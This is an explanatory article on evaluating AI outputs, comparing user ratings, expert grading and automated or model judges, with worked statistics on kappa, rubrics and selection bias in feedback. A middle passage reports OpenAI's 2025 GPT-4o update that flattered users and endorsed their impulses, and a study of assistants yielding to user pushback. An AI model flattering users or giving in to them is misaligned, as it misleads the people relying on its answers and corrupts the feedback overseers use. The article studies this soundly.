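# Who should evaluate AI outputs: users, experts or automated graders

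## What it means to judge an AI answer, and who can do it

Evaluating an AI output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, means deciding whether it is right, or at least good enough for its purpose. Developers do this when they choose between two versions of a model, and companies do it to learn whether a product works. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question does it informally when deciding whether to act on the reply. The person who asked, a specialist or a computer program can judge the output, and the three often disagree.

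An *evaluator* is the person or program that gives a verdict on an AI output. A *user rating* is a verdict from the person who asked for the output, such as a thumbs-up or a click on "correct" or "not correct". *Expert grading* is a verdict from a person qualified in the subject who did not ask the question. An *automated grader* is any program that gives verdicts. Simple ones include answer matches, which compare the output with a *reference answer* that someone has accepted as right in advance; test suites, which run the AI's code and check the results; and proof checkers, which check each step of a formal proof. A *model judge* is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. Experts and model judges often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the evaluator marks individually as met or not met.

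### What each evaluator knows

Users know what they wanted an answer for. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may get a good one and reply that it should have been vegan, though an expert cook or a program would have approved it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which gives this example, sets such personal wishes aside and examines complaints that would hold for anyone asking the same question. In its experiment, a strong model planted errors in good answers. The same model and, separately, a weaker one then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. A model judge compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time if the strong model had done the revising, and 80.9% if the weaker one had. Even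 a short complaint can therefore contain information that a capable judge misses.

Users usually lack knowledge of the subject, which is often why they asked. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students rated the correctness of AI feedback they received on physics problems. They gave correct feedback an average of 4.3 out of 5 and incorrect feedback 4.0. Only nine cases were incorrect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference, but the ratings would have been a poor way to find the errors.

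An expert can see that a dose is wrong, but doesn't know the asker's circumstances unless the question mentions them, and may disagree with another expert. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a large set of AI answers to health questions that physicians had graded against rubric criteria, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The *expert agreement level* is how often two experts agree with each other, and it is the usual standard for an automated grader. If pharmacists agree with one another on four answers in five, a program that agrees with a pharmacist on four in five is doing about as well as a second pharmacist would.

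A program can check every output, but the information it can use depends on its type. An answer match uses only the reference answer, while a model judge relies on everything it learned in training, including any gaps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of those gaps when they used the strong reviser as the judge. It picked the correctly repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only after seeing the complaint. A model judge is therefore weakest roughly where a similar model is most likely to make mistakes.

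### The same verdict again, and the right verdict

An evaluator has *reliability* if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same output, and *validity* if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

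A judge can easily be reliable without being valid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent and useless. A model judge can come close to this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges, partly by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, would have passed a check of consistency alone because it repeated its verdicts almost perfectly from run to run, but it favoured one position in the pair, straying 19 percentage points from an even split.

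Chen and colleagues argue that a judge should be tested on whether it keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the substance alone and whether it changes its verdict when an edit changes the substance. They tested judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits only rephrased the claim. Others changed what it asserted, for example by dropping a "may", and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. With the cut-offs set so that the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The second figure could not have been predicted from the first. Both figures are for one subtle kind of judgement, and a wrong dose may be easier to notice than a missing hedge.

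### Satisfaction and correctness

User ratings can be hard to interpret because a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or that the user liked it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of questions with correct and wrong AI answers, and most participants also saw a few refusals. Participants rated each answer's apparent accuracy and their satisfaction with it separately. They rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones on a five-point scale, so they had some sense of which were wrong. Yet they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals was barely above the minimum score.

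If a company measured only satisfaction, such ratings would lead it to train its assistant to guess. The participants were judging questions that the researchers had picked, with nothing at stake. A patient might feel differently about a guess, but the company couldn't learn that from a satisfaction score.

An assistant's manner can also affect how users rate it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model with several sets of instructions, one of which told it to put accuracy above agreeing with the user. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, that version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. People who talked with the more accurate version were less satisfied, at 3.76 out of 5 against 4.41. But these conversations were about contested opinions, such as the four-day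 working week, where there was no correct answer. The study therefore shows that an assistant that doesn't give in to users may get lower ratings, perhaps partly because of its tone, but not that people like wrong answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a product release that went wrong in April 2025. An update to the GPT-4o model had done well on prepared tests and pleased the small group of users who tried it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' reactions and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The experts' objection was the vaguest evidence the company had, but it was justified. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, and it later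 judged that this had probably made the problem worse, since users can favour agreeable responses.

### An example in numbers

How much can go wrong when users are the only evaluators? An invented case makes the arithmetic visible. An assistant answers 10,000 questions a month about medicines: whether two drugs go together, or what to do about a missed dose. All the numbers are made up and describe no real product. Of the 10,000 answers, 8,000 are correct and 2,000 are wrong, though the company running the assistant doesn't know this. After every answer the user clicks "correct" or "not correct". (That everybody clicks is a generous assumption.)

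Users accept 95% of the 8,000 correct answers (7,600) and reject the other 400. They accept 70% of the 2,000 wrong answers (1,400) and reject the other 600. Many users are unsure and accept whatever sounds plausible.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User clicks "correct" | 7,600 | 1,400 | 9,000 |
| User clicks "not correct" | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

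The company sees only the right-hand column, so it reports that 90% of answers are correct when 80% are. The difference of 1,000 answers is the 1,400 wrong answers that users accepted minus the 400 correct ones they rejected. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If users had rejected 1,400 correct answers instead of 400, the company would have reported exactly 80%, despite 2,800 mistaken verdicts. Someone who knew how often users err in each direction could calculate the true 80% from the reported 90%, but nobody can learn those rates from the clicks alone.

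The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs on which two evaluators give the same verdict. Users and a flawless evaluator would agree on the 7,600 correct answers that users accepted and the 600 wrong answers that they rejected, which is 8,200 out of 10,000, or 82%. A person who clicked "correct" every time without reading would agree with the flawless evaluator almost as often, on 80% of answers.

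*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement actually observed, p_o, subtracts the agreement that chance would give, p_e, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To find p_e, imagine that users handed out the same 9,000 "correct" clicks at random. An answer would then be correct and get a "correct" click with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. It would be wrong and get a "not correct" click with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.74, and so

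κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

A kappa of 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. The person who clicks "correct" every time gets exactly 0.

Correcting for chance agreement can also make programs look much less reliable. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human verdicts, has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably accounts for only part of the drop, because the 85% figure leaves out pairs that the human graders called a tie.

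*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), a study of model judges, used kappa in an early version, then switched to the closely related Scott's pi because kappa has known theoretical problems. Scott's pi averages how often the two evaluators give each verdict and computes chance agreement from that. For the medicine assistant it comes to 0.29, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters there. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant improves until 95% of its answers are correct, while users still accept 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Agreement rises to about 92% and kappa falls to 0.22, although the users are as good at judging as before.

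Two other numbers stay fixed in that case, because each is calculated from a single column of the table. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator marks as correct, here 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that an evaluator marks as wrong, here 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. A stricter evaluator than these users, also hypothetical, accepts 80% of the correct answers but only 10% of the wrong ones.

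| | Users | Stricter evaluator | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate with the truth | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0 |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1,400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct answers rejected | 400 | 1,600 | 0 |

The users and the stricter evaluator have the same agreement rate. For a medicine assistant, the stricter evaluator is clearly better, because the users accept seven times as many wrong answers. For an assistant that suggests films, the users may well be the better choice, because they reject far fewer good suggestions. Kappa differs between the two evaluators, but it doesn't show which mistake each tends to make, and the choice depends on that.

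### What the three cost and how far they reach

The choice of evaluator depends on availability and cost as well as error rates, so not every answer about medicines goes to a pharmacist. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) observes that physicians are hard enough to recruit that researchers commonly use model judges instead. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between people, who judge context and appropriateness well but are slow and expensive, and model judges, which scale but share the biases of the models they assess.

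Anthropic advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly less accurate automated grading over a few that people grade carefully by hand. This is sound advice when the grader's errors are random, because they average out over many questions, but when the errors are systematic, more questions only make the wrong figure look more precise. Chehbouni and colleagues also list the low cost of model judges among the assumptions that need more scrutiny. Human verdicts are needed to show whether a judge can be trusted, and they cost money.

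| Evaluator | Cost per verdict | Speed | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Almost nothing | Immediate | Only the answers that users choose to rate | Accepts a wrong answer that sounds plausible or pleases |
| Expert | High | Slow, and recruitment comes first | A small sample | Misses what the asker needed; differs from other experts on borderline answers |
| Automated grader | Low, after the work of setting it up | Fast | Every answer | Makes the same mistake every time, such as rejecting an unfamiliar wording or sharing the AI's own blind spot |

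## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct answer before grading starts, and that decision largely determines who can grade. Suppose the company behind the medicine assistant counts an answer as correct if it matches the leaflet in the packet. A program can then do most of the grading. If a correct answer is one that a careful pharmacist would have given, the company needs pharmacists to grade it. If a correct answer is one that solved the patient's problem, only the patient can judge that.

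### What an answer can be checked against

Some outputs can be checked against a reference answer. If a patient asks how many hours to leave between two doses of paracetamol, the correct number is in the leaflet. Benchmark designers sometimes narrow their questions so that answers can be checked this way. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, note that tests of web research often demand a single short string or number so that a program can compare it with the reference, which leaves longer reports untested. Reference answers can also be wrong. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, had AI agents review 19 spreadsheet tasks whose grading criteria had needed repair, and the agents found a faulty reference solution in 11. These tasks were already suspect, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere.

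A program can check other outputs by running them. A developer who asks an AI to fix a bug can run the project's test suite, which accepts any fix that works, including one nobody had thought of. It also accepts a fix that breaks something the tests don't cover. The medicine assistant produces little that a program can check this way, though if it writes out a schedule of doses, a program can add up the tablets.

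Many outputs need a specialist to judge them. For example, if someone with kidney disease asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, the answer depends on how well their kidneys work, what else they take and how long the pain is likely to last. Reports and spreadsheets often need a specialist too, because they can be right in some respects and wrong in others.

Only the user can judge the remaining outputs. For example, an assistant might suggest that a patient who keeps forgetting an evening tablet leave the packet beside the toothbrush. A pharmacist can confirm that the suggestion is harmless, but only the patient can find out whether it works. A single reply may well contain a number from the leaflet, a medical judgement and a practical tip, so sorting the parts of an answer often makes more sense than sorting whole answers.

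### Four forms of question

The simplest method is to mark each answer correct or incorrect, which works well when the subject has definite answers. In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam-type questions, three annotators labelled 600 AI responses this way, and their agreement ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 depending on which model produced the responses.

Longer answers are harder to grade, because one evaluator may forgive a wrong sentence among nine right ones while another rejects the whole answer. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness, corrected for chance, was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance was 0.71 for whole answers and 0.32 for sentences. A sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer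 much more than its correctness does.

Judging answers sentence by sentence also took longer than judging them whole, about 460 seconds per answer against 239. At those speeds, pharmacists would need about 1,277 hours to grade the medicine assistant's 10,000 monthly answers by sentence, or 665 hours to grade them whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave results close to rating six, with about half the effort.

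A scale, such as one to five, records degrees of quality but gives evaluators more room to differ. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators using a five-level scale chose the same level 68% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance was higher once the levels were merged into two. Bologna and colleagues merged their five points into three because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" mainly added variability. A company that uses a scale still has to decide which score is good enough for a patient.

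Evaluators can also choose the better of two outputs. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), this often produces more agreement than rating on a scale because the task is simpler. The level of agreement varies a lot, however. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.4, and agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Experts comparing scholarly answers in *ResearchQA* (2025) agreed 84% of the time. These choices can show which version of an assistant is better, but not how often either is wrong. To account for this, *ResearchQA* let experts answer "both bad".

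Agreement can also be high when evaluators use a rubric. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts on single criteria, with a kappa of 0.82.

### The same texts under six methods

These figures come from different subjects and evaluators, so the form of the question explains only some of the variation. Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, kept the texts the same and varied the method in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* Twenty participants judged eight texts, a good and a bad one from each of four models, for honesty and comprehensibility. Five people used each method: yes or no, a five-point scale, a choice between two texts, and picking the best and worst of four. All could also comment in writing, and the researchers interviewed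 them afterwards.

GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last under all four methods, but the order of the two models between them varied by method. The researchers also estimated the cost of telling the four models apart, with participants paid €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per participant | Participants needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
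| Yes or no | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Choice between two | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

The estimates of how many participants each method needs are rough because they are based on only five people per method, so the scale's apparent savings are uncertain. Choosing between two texts was slow partly because eight texts make 28 pairs, whereas a company comparing two versions of its assistant would have only one pair per question. The study also didn't measure the reliability of any method.

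In interviews, nearly half of the participants said they had found it hard to tell whether a text was honest, and some couldn't separate readability from fluency. They had rated all three qualities anyway, so these problems didn't show in the ratings. Two of the five people who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true".

### Why experts agree on criteria and disagree on winners

The highest agreement comes from MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as assessing a city's roofs for solar panels from maps and council records. For each task, a professional spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing a rubric, which had 71 criteria on average. Singh and colleagues then took one AI output for each of 50 tasks. Three experts, who didn't know which model had produced it, marked each criterion as pass or fail and explained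 why. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance.

Singh and colleagues expected the experts to agree almost unanimously because the criteria were factual: a computed value within a stated tolerance, a required field, an explicit formatting rule. They also selected the more important criteria, so the figure may not hold for minor ones. An automated grader using the same rubrics agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts (kappa = 0.91). It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed.

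The experts applied a standard that somebody else had written, and three experts asked to write their own might have produced three different rubrics. A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. The HealthBench physicians also had criteria and still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Small disagreements on individual criteria also add up. If two experts agree on each of five criteria 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five only 77% of the time.

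Other evaluations ask for an overall preference. GDPval, another benchmark of professional work, relies mainly on blind comparisons of two work products. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such verdicts diverge. Evaluators chose which of two answers was better overall and which had more of particular qualities, such as clarity or detail. Seven people agreed with one another on 92.3% of the quality comparisons but on only 62.1% of the overall choices. Most of their 23 cases had been picked because model judges disagreed about them, so the 62.1% is lower than usual. Across about 50,000 pairs, 21 model judges agreed on 88.2% of the quality comparisons and 74.0% of the overall choices.

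In one case, 19 model judges compared two answers about working out at home. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. They split 11 to 8 on which was better because they weighted these qualities differently and had no instructions on how to weight them. Two accountants comparing financial reports can disagree in the same way if one report has clearer charts and the other has fewer gaps.

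Differences in weighting explain only part of the disagreement. When two model judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. A rubric that states the expected answer helps with factual disagreement too, because the evaluator no longer has to know the fact.

### Who should write the criteria

Experts may not think of everything that matters in a good answer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written for the same tasks by ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users who had once had help from such professionals, and five language models. Each read a request to an AI and wrote criteria for a good response, then saw three AI responses and could revise or add to the criteria.

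For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar, with no limit specified. Before seeing any responses, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions for the AI to ask, while lay users and models wrote none. Lay users cared about layout from the start, but experts mentioned it only after seeing the responses.

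After seeing the responses, experts and lay users added criteria for what was missing or wrong. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after a response had recommended it. The models mostly described what the responses already contained, and all three groups shifted somewhat toward doing this. This is risky because an AI will do well on criteria derived from its own output.

Szymanski and colleagues propose working in stages. Experts first write criteria from the task alone, before they see any output. At this stage, models can draft basic checks that the response covers the request and help reword vague criteria. Lay users contribute when they try out the product, which the developer would ask them to do anyway. If money remains, experts return to check the outputs for errors and omissions. The procedure is untested in practice, and the study didn't examine whether any group's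 criteria led to better grading. It used 2024 models with minimal instructions, so newer models may write less generic criteria.

### From one question to five rubric lines

According to *Rubricon* (2026), a good criterion is specific, has a yes-or-no answer and can be graded independently of the others. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a rubric shouldn't penalize the same error twice. Vagueness is easy to overlook. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet task that requires that no other sheet be modified. If the AI changes a heading's style on another sheet, some graders will count that as a modification and others won't.

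"Is this dosage advice right?" is vague in the same way. Suppose a patient writes to the medicine assistant at 2 pm, having taken two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon, and asks when to take more. The leaflet allows one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. A pharmacist could turn the question into these lines:

| Rubric line | Evaluator |
|---|---|
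| The answer gives 4 pm as the earliest time for the next dose | Automated grader (answer match) |
| The doses add up to no more than eight tablets in 24 hours | Automated grader (calculation) |
| The answer warns that some cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol | Automated grader (model judge) |
| Nothing else in the answer could harm this patient | Expert (pharmacist) |
| The patient knew what to do after reading it | User |

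The pharmacist writes the first three lines but doesn't have to grade them. The company still has to decide how to combine the lines. If it only counts how many lines an answer passes, a dangerous answer can score four out of five. A safer rule is to mark an answer wrong if it fails the first, second or fourth line. The last line measures whether the answer was useful, and a patient could truthfully say yes to it after reading a wrong answer.

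A rubric line as precise as "4 pm" fits only this patient. To grade 10,000 different questions a month, the company would need general lines, such as "gives the interval stated in the leaflet", and a grader with access to the leaflets. With precise rubrics, it could cover only a sample of the questions.

### Errors that nobody thought to list

Critics object that a rubric can only catch the errors its writer foresaw. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by planting one medical error at a time in AI answers and grading both versions with the same rubric. On three medical benchmarks, the most common result was an unchanged score. In one illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe original. With HealthBench's rubrics, the original scored higher about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.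 A rubric can't list every possible wrong dose, and dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although clinicians agreed that they could change a patient's treatment.

One approach is to list kinds of error instead of defining a correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that errors are often easier to list than the ways an answer can be right. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had planted, graders caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the graders had been told what to look for, and they often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

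Rubric writers can also look for gaps by comparing several attempts at the same task. If two attempts differ in a way that matters but get the same score, a criterion is missing. Hasanbeig and colleagues built a system based on this idea, and its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote without it. But the system also had access to the reference solution's changes to the spreadsheet, so comparing attempts may have contributed little to that improvement. In a separate trial with attempts from three model families, repairing the rubrics raised their coverage of the required fixes on 27 tasks from 38.5% to 48.6%. Some repairs made the rubrics worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

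A third approach is to check each claim in the answer against outside evidence, whether or not the rubric mentions it. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, and it caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

These methods weaken the objection but don't remove it, so the paracetamol rubric has a fourth line, "Nothing else could harm this patient", which a pharmacist judges. This is a poor criterion for a weak automated grader because it includes no fact to check, but a pharmacist can supply the missing knowledge. When the pharmacist finds an error that the other lines missed, the company can add a line for it and should then regrade the answers that passed under the old rubric.

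## Collecting ratings from users

Only the patient can grade the last line of the paracetamol rubric, which is whether they knew what to do after reading the answer. A company can ask its users about such things or infer them from what users do next. Either way, it gets information from only a minority of users, who tend to differ from the rest.

### Four ways to hear from users

Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A click takes a second but doesn't show the reason for the rating, so some companies ask a follow-up question. *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) describes how Trendyol, Türkiye's largest online marketplace, does this for an assistant that answers product questions. Dissatisfied shoppers can choose one of four reasons: the answer was irrelevant, incomplete, unclear or misleading.

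A short survey can collect ratings on several aspects of an interaction. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people who had shopped with an AI assistant rated statements from one to five, including "I found the interaction enjoyable" and "The assistant's responses matched product information". Shoppers can rate the first from their own experience, but to rate the second properly they would have to look up the product, and the company can't tell from the ratings who did.

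In a side-by-side vote, users see two answers to their own question and pick the better one. Public leaderboards rank models this way.

Users also give feedback without being asked, in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish praise from four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, supplies a correction, or asks for clarification. A program that collects such reactions needs a rule for the ambiguous ones. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. This rule discards many reactions, but it avoids counting a patient's "thanks anyway, I'll ring the pharmacy" as approval of the answer.

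### How much each channel catches

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) compared two of these channels in a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, the 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totaling about 36,000 turns. They used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, the medicine assistant would collect about 60 ratings a month.

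The researchers then had a language model label the sentiment of every message that followed an AI answer. The model labeled pasted error messages as negative, so it reread those messages without the pasted text. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which gave a signal on 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons. The method can't use the first message of a conversation, so it gave no signal for the third of conversations in which the developer wrote only once. That share would probably be higher for the medicine assistant, because a patient who has learned when to take the next tablet has little reason to write again.

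When two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time, and 85% for negative messages. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were slightly less likely to come back later (the correlation between sentiment and returning was 0.15). Nam and colleagues point out that all of this concerns satisfaction, not correctness.

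Liu and colleagues found far more feedback when they read conversations from two public collections and labelled every user message after the first. From the fifth turn on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They probably found more partly because they counted a rephrased request as feedback even if its tone was neutral. Many of their conversations also came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback. Feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini caught 36% of the messages with feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Newer models would probably do better, though even the human annotators didn't always agree (kappa = 0.70).

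### Who clicks

In the earlier example, every user of the medicine assistant clicked "correct" or "not correct". Suppose now that clicking is optional. If 1% of the same 9,000 satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the 1,000 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company gets 90 positive clicks and 40 negative ones, so its dashboard shows 69% positive. It would have shown 90% if everybody had clicked, while 80% of the answers are correct.

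The drop from 90% to 69% is *selection bias*, because the people who respond differ from those who don't in what the company wants to measure. Here the bias lowers the figure, whereas the users' own errors had raised it from 80% to 90%. If 2.25% of the dissatisfied users had clicked instead of 4%, the two effects would have happened to cancel out and the dashboard would have shown exactly 80%.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this, as with any systematic error. If the company makes the buttons bigger and both groups click ten times as often, it gets 900 positive clicks and 400 negative ones. The positive share is still 69%, but the margin of error falls from about 8 percentage points to about 2.5.

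The balance of positive and negative feedback also depends on the channel. In the Google developers' messages, negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Trendyol, which asks shoppers for a rating after each answer, gets 77% positive ratings. The two products differ in many ways, but a company that switched from one channel to the other could easily mistake the resulting shift in feedback for a change in quality.

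If the company knew that dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click, it could divide the 40 negative clicks by four and recover the 90%. It doesn't know this, and the clicks can't reveal it. Each row of this table produces the same 90 positive and 40 negative clicks:

| Satisfied users, out of 10,000 | Share of satisfied users who click | Share of dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
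| 6,000 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 1.125% | 2% |
| 9,000 | 1% | 4% |

### Correcting the bias with assumptions about clicking

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) sets out this problem formally. There are two observed counts and three unknowns, so estimating the unknowns requires information from outside the data. The paper's correction is Bayesian, meaning it starts from stated assumptions, called *priors*, and revises them using the data.

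A program first groups the questions by topic and weights each topic by its share of all questions instead of its share of clicks. If patients mostly click after asking about side effects, this stops side effects from dominating the score. The weighting doesn't help when dissatisfied users click more often within each topic, so Morandi and Viswanathan add two priors, both with wide margins. They assume that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users click about 2.5 times as often. They assume almost nothing about the share of good answers.

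To test the method, they needed answers whose true ratings were known, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 has scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user, and 62.5% of the answers met that threshold. Then they simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied as when satisfied.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
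|---|---|
| Average of the clicks | 26% |
| Weighting by topic only | 36–38% |
| Weighting by topic, with priors about clicking | 55% (95% interval: 38–72%) |
| True share | 62.5% |

In 50 repetitions with new simulated clicking habits, the interval always contained the true share, but it was typically about 40 points wide, too wide for comparing two versions of an assistant. As the maximum bias varied from none to thirtyfold, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points and the plain average by 2.5 to 43 points. With no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the plain average was more accurate because the correction adjusted for a bias that didn't exist.

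The test conditions were also rather favorable to the method. The simulated satisfied users clicked 7% of the time on average, exactly the rate set in the prior. Simulated users overall clicked on about 17% of answers, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan put the usual rate in real products at 0.5% to 5%.

A real company has to estimate its priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating them from the dashboard, provisionally assuming that half of the users are satisfied. For the medicine assistant, this gives badly wrong results. Its users give a thumbs-up to 0.9% of answers and a thumbs-down to 0.4%. The method doubles the first figure to get a click rate of 1.8% for satisfied users. It then divides the second figure by the first, which makes dissatisfied users 0.44 times as likely to click as satisfied users, when they are actually four times as likely. Together, the two priors imply that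 50% of users are satisfied, but only because the method assumed this at the start.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the assumption does little harm as long as the true share lies between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than any commercial product needs. Yet they cite a deployed product with an estimated share of 83%, which is outside that range. A safer way to learn about clicking habits is to contact a random sample of users, whether or not they clicked, and get most of them to answer. Even a perfect correction would only recover the share of users who are satisfied (90%), not the share of answers that are correct (80%).

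### Public voting leaderboards

Side-by-side votes avoid part of this problem, because a harsh voter is equally harsh on both answers. Visitors to Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025 and over 5 million by February 2026.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, explains how votes become scores. Each model gets a strength β, and a regression finds the strengths that best predict the votes:

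P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The published scores are these strengths on a larger scale. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. On the usual scale, a gap of 24 points means the leader would win about 53% of votes between the two models. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. In early September, IT之家 had listed the leader's score with a margin of ±5 after 27,189 votes, so neighbouring places are often effectively tied.

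The larger question is what the votes measure. IT之家 notes that they reflect users' preferences and not a test of ability. Botnation's *Chatbot Arena*, a guide from a chatbot vendor, reports that voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers even when these are no more accurate. LMSYS's remedy, called style control, adds a term to the regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B)))

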